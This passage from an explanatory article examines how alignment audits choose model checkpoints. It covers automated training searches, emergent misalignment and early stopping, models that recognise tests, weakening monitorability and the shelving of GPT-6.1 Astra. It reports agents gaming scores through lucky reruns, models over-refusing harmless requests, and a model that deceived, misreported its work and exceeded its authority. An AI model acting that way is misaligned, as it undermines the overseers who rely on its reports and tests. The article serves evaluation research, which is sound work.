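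| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 67% | A new family of disguises |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | New questions with false premises and repeated pushback |

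The method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. If the methods had no real effect, ten wins out of ten would happen about one time in 1,000. The researchers then chose the leading method with the highest held-out score and tested it with Petri. It beat the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length, and its held-out gain carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

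This is good evidence that training on alignment tests can improve behaviour on other tests, at least in small models that don't behave deceptively. It doesn't show how much the held-out benchmark contributed to the choice, because the main comparison is with the untrained model, not with the method that would have been chosen on the search score alone.

### Tests that the search can exploit

The result depended on using several search benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The method would probably have passed an audit that used fresh questions from the first benchmark.

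The methods with the highest search scores also did little better on Petri than the others. The researchers ranked the methods for two behaviours by search score and tested four for each behaviour with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
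| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method had already achieved nearly all of the improvement. Proxy divergence could explain this, but four methods per behaviour are too few to tell a real plateau from slow progress. A real plateau would be another reason to use the search score only to make a shortlist.

An alignment audit also needs a check on helpfulness, because a model can look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents optimised ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but failed a check for refusing harmless requests, and the best model that passed scored only 21.6. An audit that measured only safety would therefore have returned a much less helpful model. Of the 73 models that the checks rejected, 69 refused too many harmless requests.

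In these larger searches, the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The same applies to an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But this was the highest of more than 50 attempts, which were guided by the same score, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured only the ten behaviours they were trying to improve.

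Some agents also exploited selection bias on purpose. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

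### Stopping before misalignment appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied a case where the best checkpoint may come before the end of the run. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it say in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people or seize power. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Most models had two runs with different random seeds.

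The alignment test had 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Only two of the 12 models became significantly misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. For these seven runs, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than its secure copy. The runs lasted about 40 training steps.

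| Model | Run | Latest "safe" step | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping at the safe checkpoint kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task, and the average over all seven was 93%. Developers would not have detected the loss of alignment in time from the task score. In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, alignment stayed close to that of the secure copy until step 8, then fell sharply when the task was almost complete.

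These results are encouraging, but "not significantly worse" is a lenient definition of safe. At the end of training, one insecure model scored 1.34 points below its secure copy, and the researchers counted it as not misaligned because the measurements were too noisy to establish a difference. They counted another model, with a smaller gap of 1.02 points, as misaligned. A checkpoint classed as safe could therefore have a larger gap than a model classed as misaligned.

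Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes makes this problem worse. Suppose a model is somewhat misaligned at all eight checkpoints and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one checkpoint passes. The evidence for DeepSeek-V3.1 is stronger because both runs stopped passing after step 8 and ended with gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points.

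A stricter rule would set a tolerance, the largest harm developers will accept, and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. A measured gap of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.2 is not statistically significant, but the true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.7. The checkpoint would pass with a tolerance of 1 point and fail with a tolerance of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues' check for lost capabilities has the same weakness. It rejected a model only if the model scored clearly below the original. With 200 to 300 questions, this allowed drops of up to 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the score on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed the check.

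### One alignment test can miss another problem

Schreiber and Goldstein also checked their models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. Fifteen runs got worse on at least one of the two measures, but only 5 got worse on both. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the sentence test allowed training to continue to step 36, but the last safe checkpoint on TruthfulQA was step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. A developer who used only the sentence test would have chosen a checkpoint that was already less truthful.

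Stopping early works only if the model learns the task before the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the sentence test. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 had made, on average, only 39% of their total improvement in training loss by their last safe checkpoint. None had reached 90%. The bad advice was itself a form of the harm that the test measured, so learning the task was hard to separate from becoming misaligned.

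TruthfulQA scores fell in 7 of the 12 medical runs. The paper reports that early stopping avoided the fall in 4 of 6 cases while keeping at least 90% of the improvement in loss. Those 6 cases exclude the one run with no safe checkpoint. If that run is included, the rate is 4 of 7, or 57% instead of 67%.

An early checkpoint may also have misaligned tendencies that the ordinary test doesn't reveal. The researchers gave models instructions such as playing an evil character and measured how often the answers were misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the rates were 43% to 48% at the early checkpoint, 52% to 53% after full training and 21% to 27% for the secure copy. Stopping early had hidden most of the problem without removing it. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the early checkpoint was much closer to the secure copy. Under the "evil" instructions, its rates were 45% at the early checkpoint, 74% after full training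 and 36% for the secure copy. An alignment audit should therefore include attempts to provoke bad behaviour in the checkpoint that developers plan to return.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which can distort the choice of checkpoint even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose one checkpoint behaves well 70% of the time in real use and recognises 20% of the tests, while a later one behaves well 60% of the time and recognises 80% of the tests. If both behave well in 95% of the tests they recognise, and as they do in real use in the rest, their audit scores are 75% and 88%. Choosing the higher score would select the worse checkpoint.

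An audit can also make models look less aligned than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test of whether agents respected warnings and in comparable real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

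The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions and therefore to ignore the warnings. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong aim moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

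This could easily make a comparison between checkpoints misleading. Suppose one checkpoint guesses the right aim 70% of the time and another 40% of the time, and both guess the wrong aim otherwise. With the success rates above, they would score 50% and 38%, even if they would behave identically in real use. The study matched tests to real tasks only approximately, so the size of the gap it found is uncertain.

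An alignment audit can therefore become less reliable even if no one rereads it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the limits of fixed tests and describes combining them with monitoring and with auditing agents that search for failures. Infobae reports that each new generation of OpenAI's models is better at noticing artificial data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools. A new model may recognize a test that last year's model did not. Even a simulation based on real conversations can be recognizable if its tools respond inconsistently.

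Chen and colleagues' larger searches rejected methods that made models more aware of being tested. This check depends on visible signs of awareness, which may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than expected. If a checkpoint stops mentioning tests in its reasoning, it may no longer recognise them, or it may still recognise them but not write about them.

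### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra on alignment grounds in September 2026. It confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

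Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was nonetheless better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before a job was done. This persistence may be part of the reason it exceeded its authority, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described balancing persistence with staying within authority as difficult. A selection rule based on task completion alone would have favoured this model.

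OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, which is closer to reversion than to the kind of fresh start that preserves the 50% figure. That is a sensible use of an expensive model, and a diagnosis may lead to a real improvement. But the failed tests then help to shape the next candidate, so passing them is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The shelved model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that these were not named, so outsiders can't tell whether the later model faced the same tests or new ones.

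Outside assessors could run tests that the developers don't see. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is to examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers. This could reveal problems that a behavioural test misses, since a model that hides its intentions in a test still can't change the record of what its training rewarded. If the assessors report only whether a model passed, their tests should also stay informative for longer.
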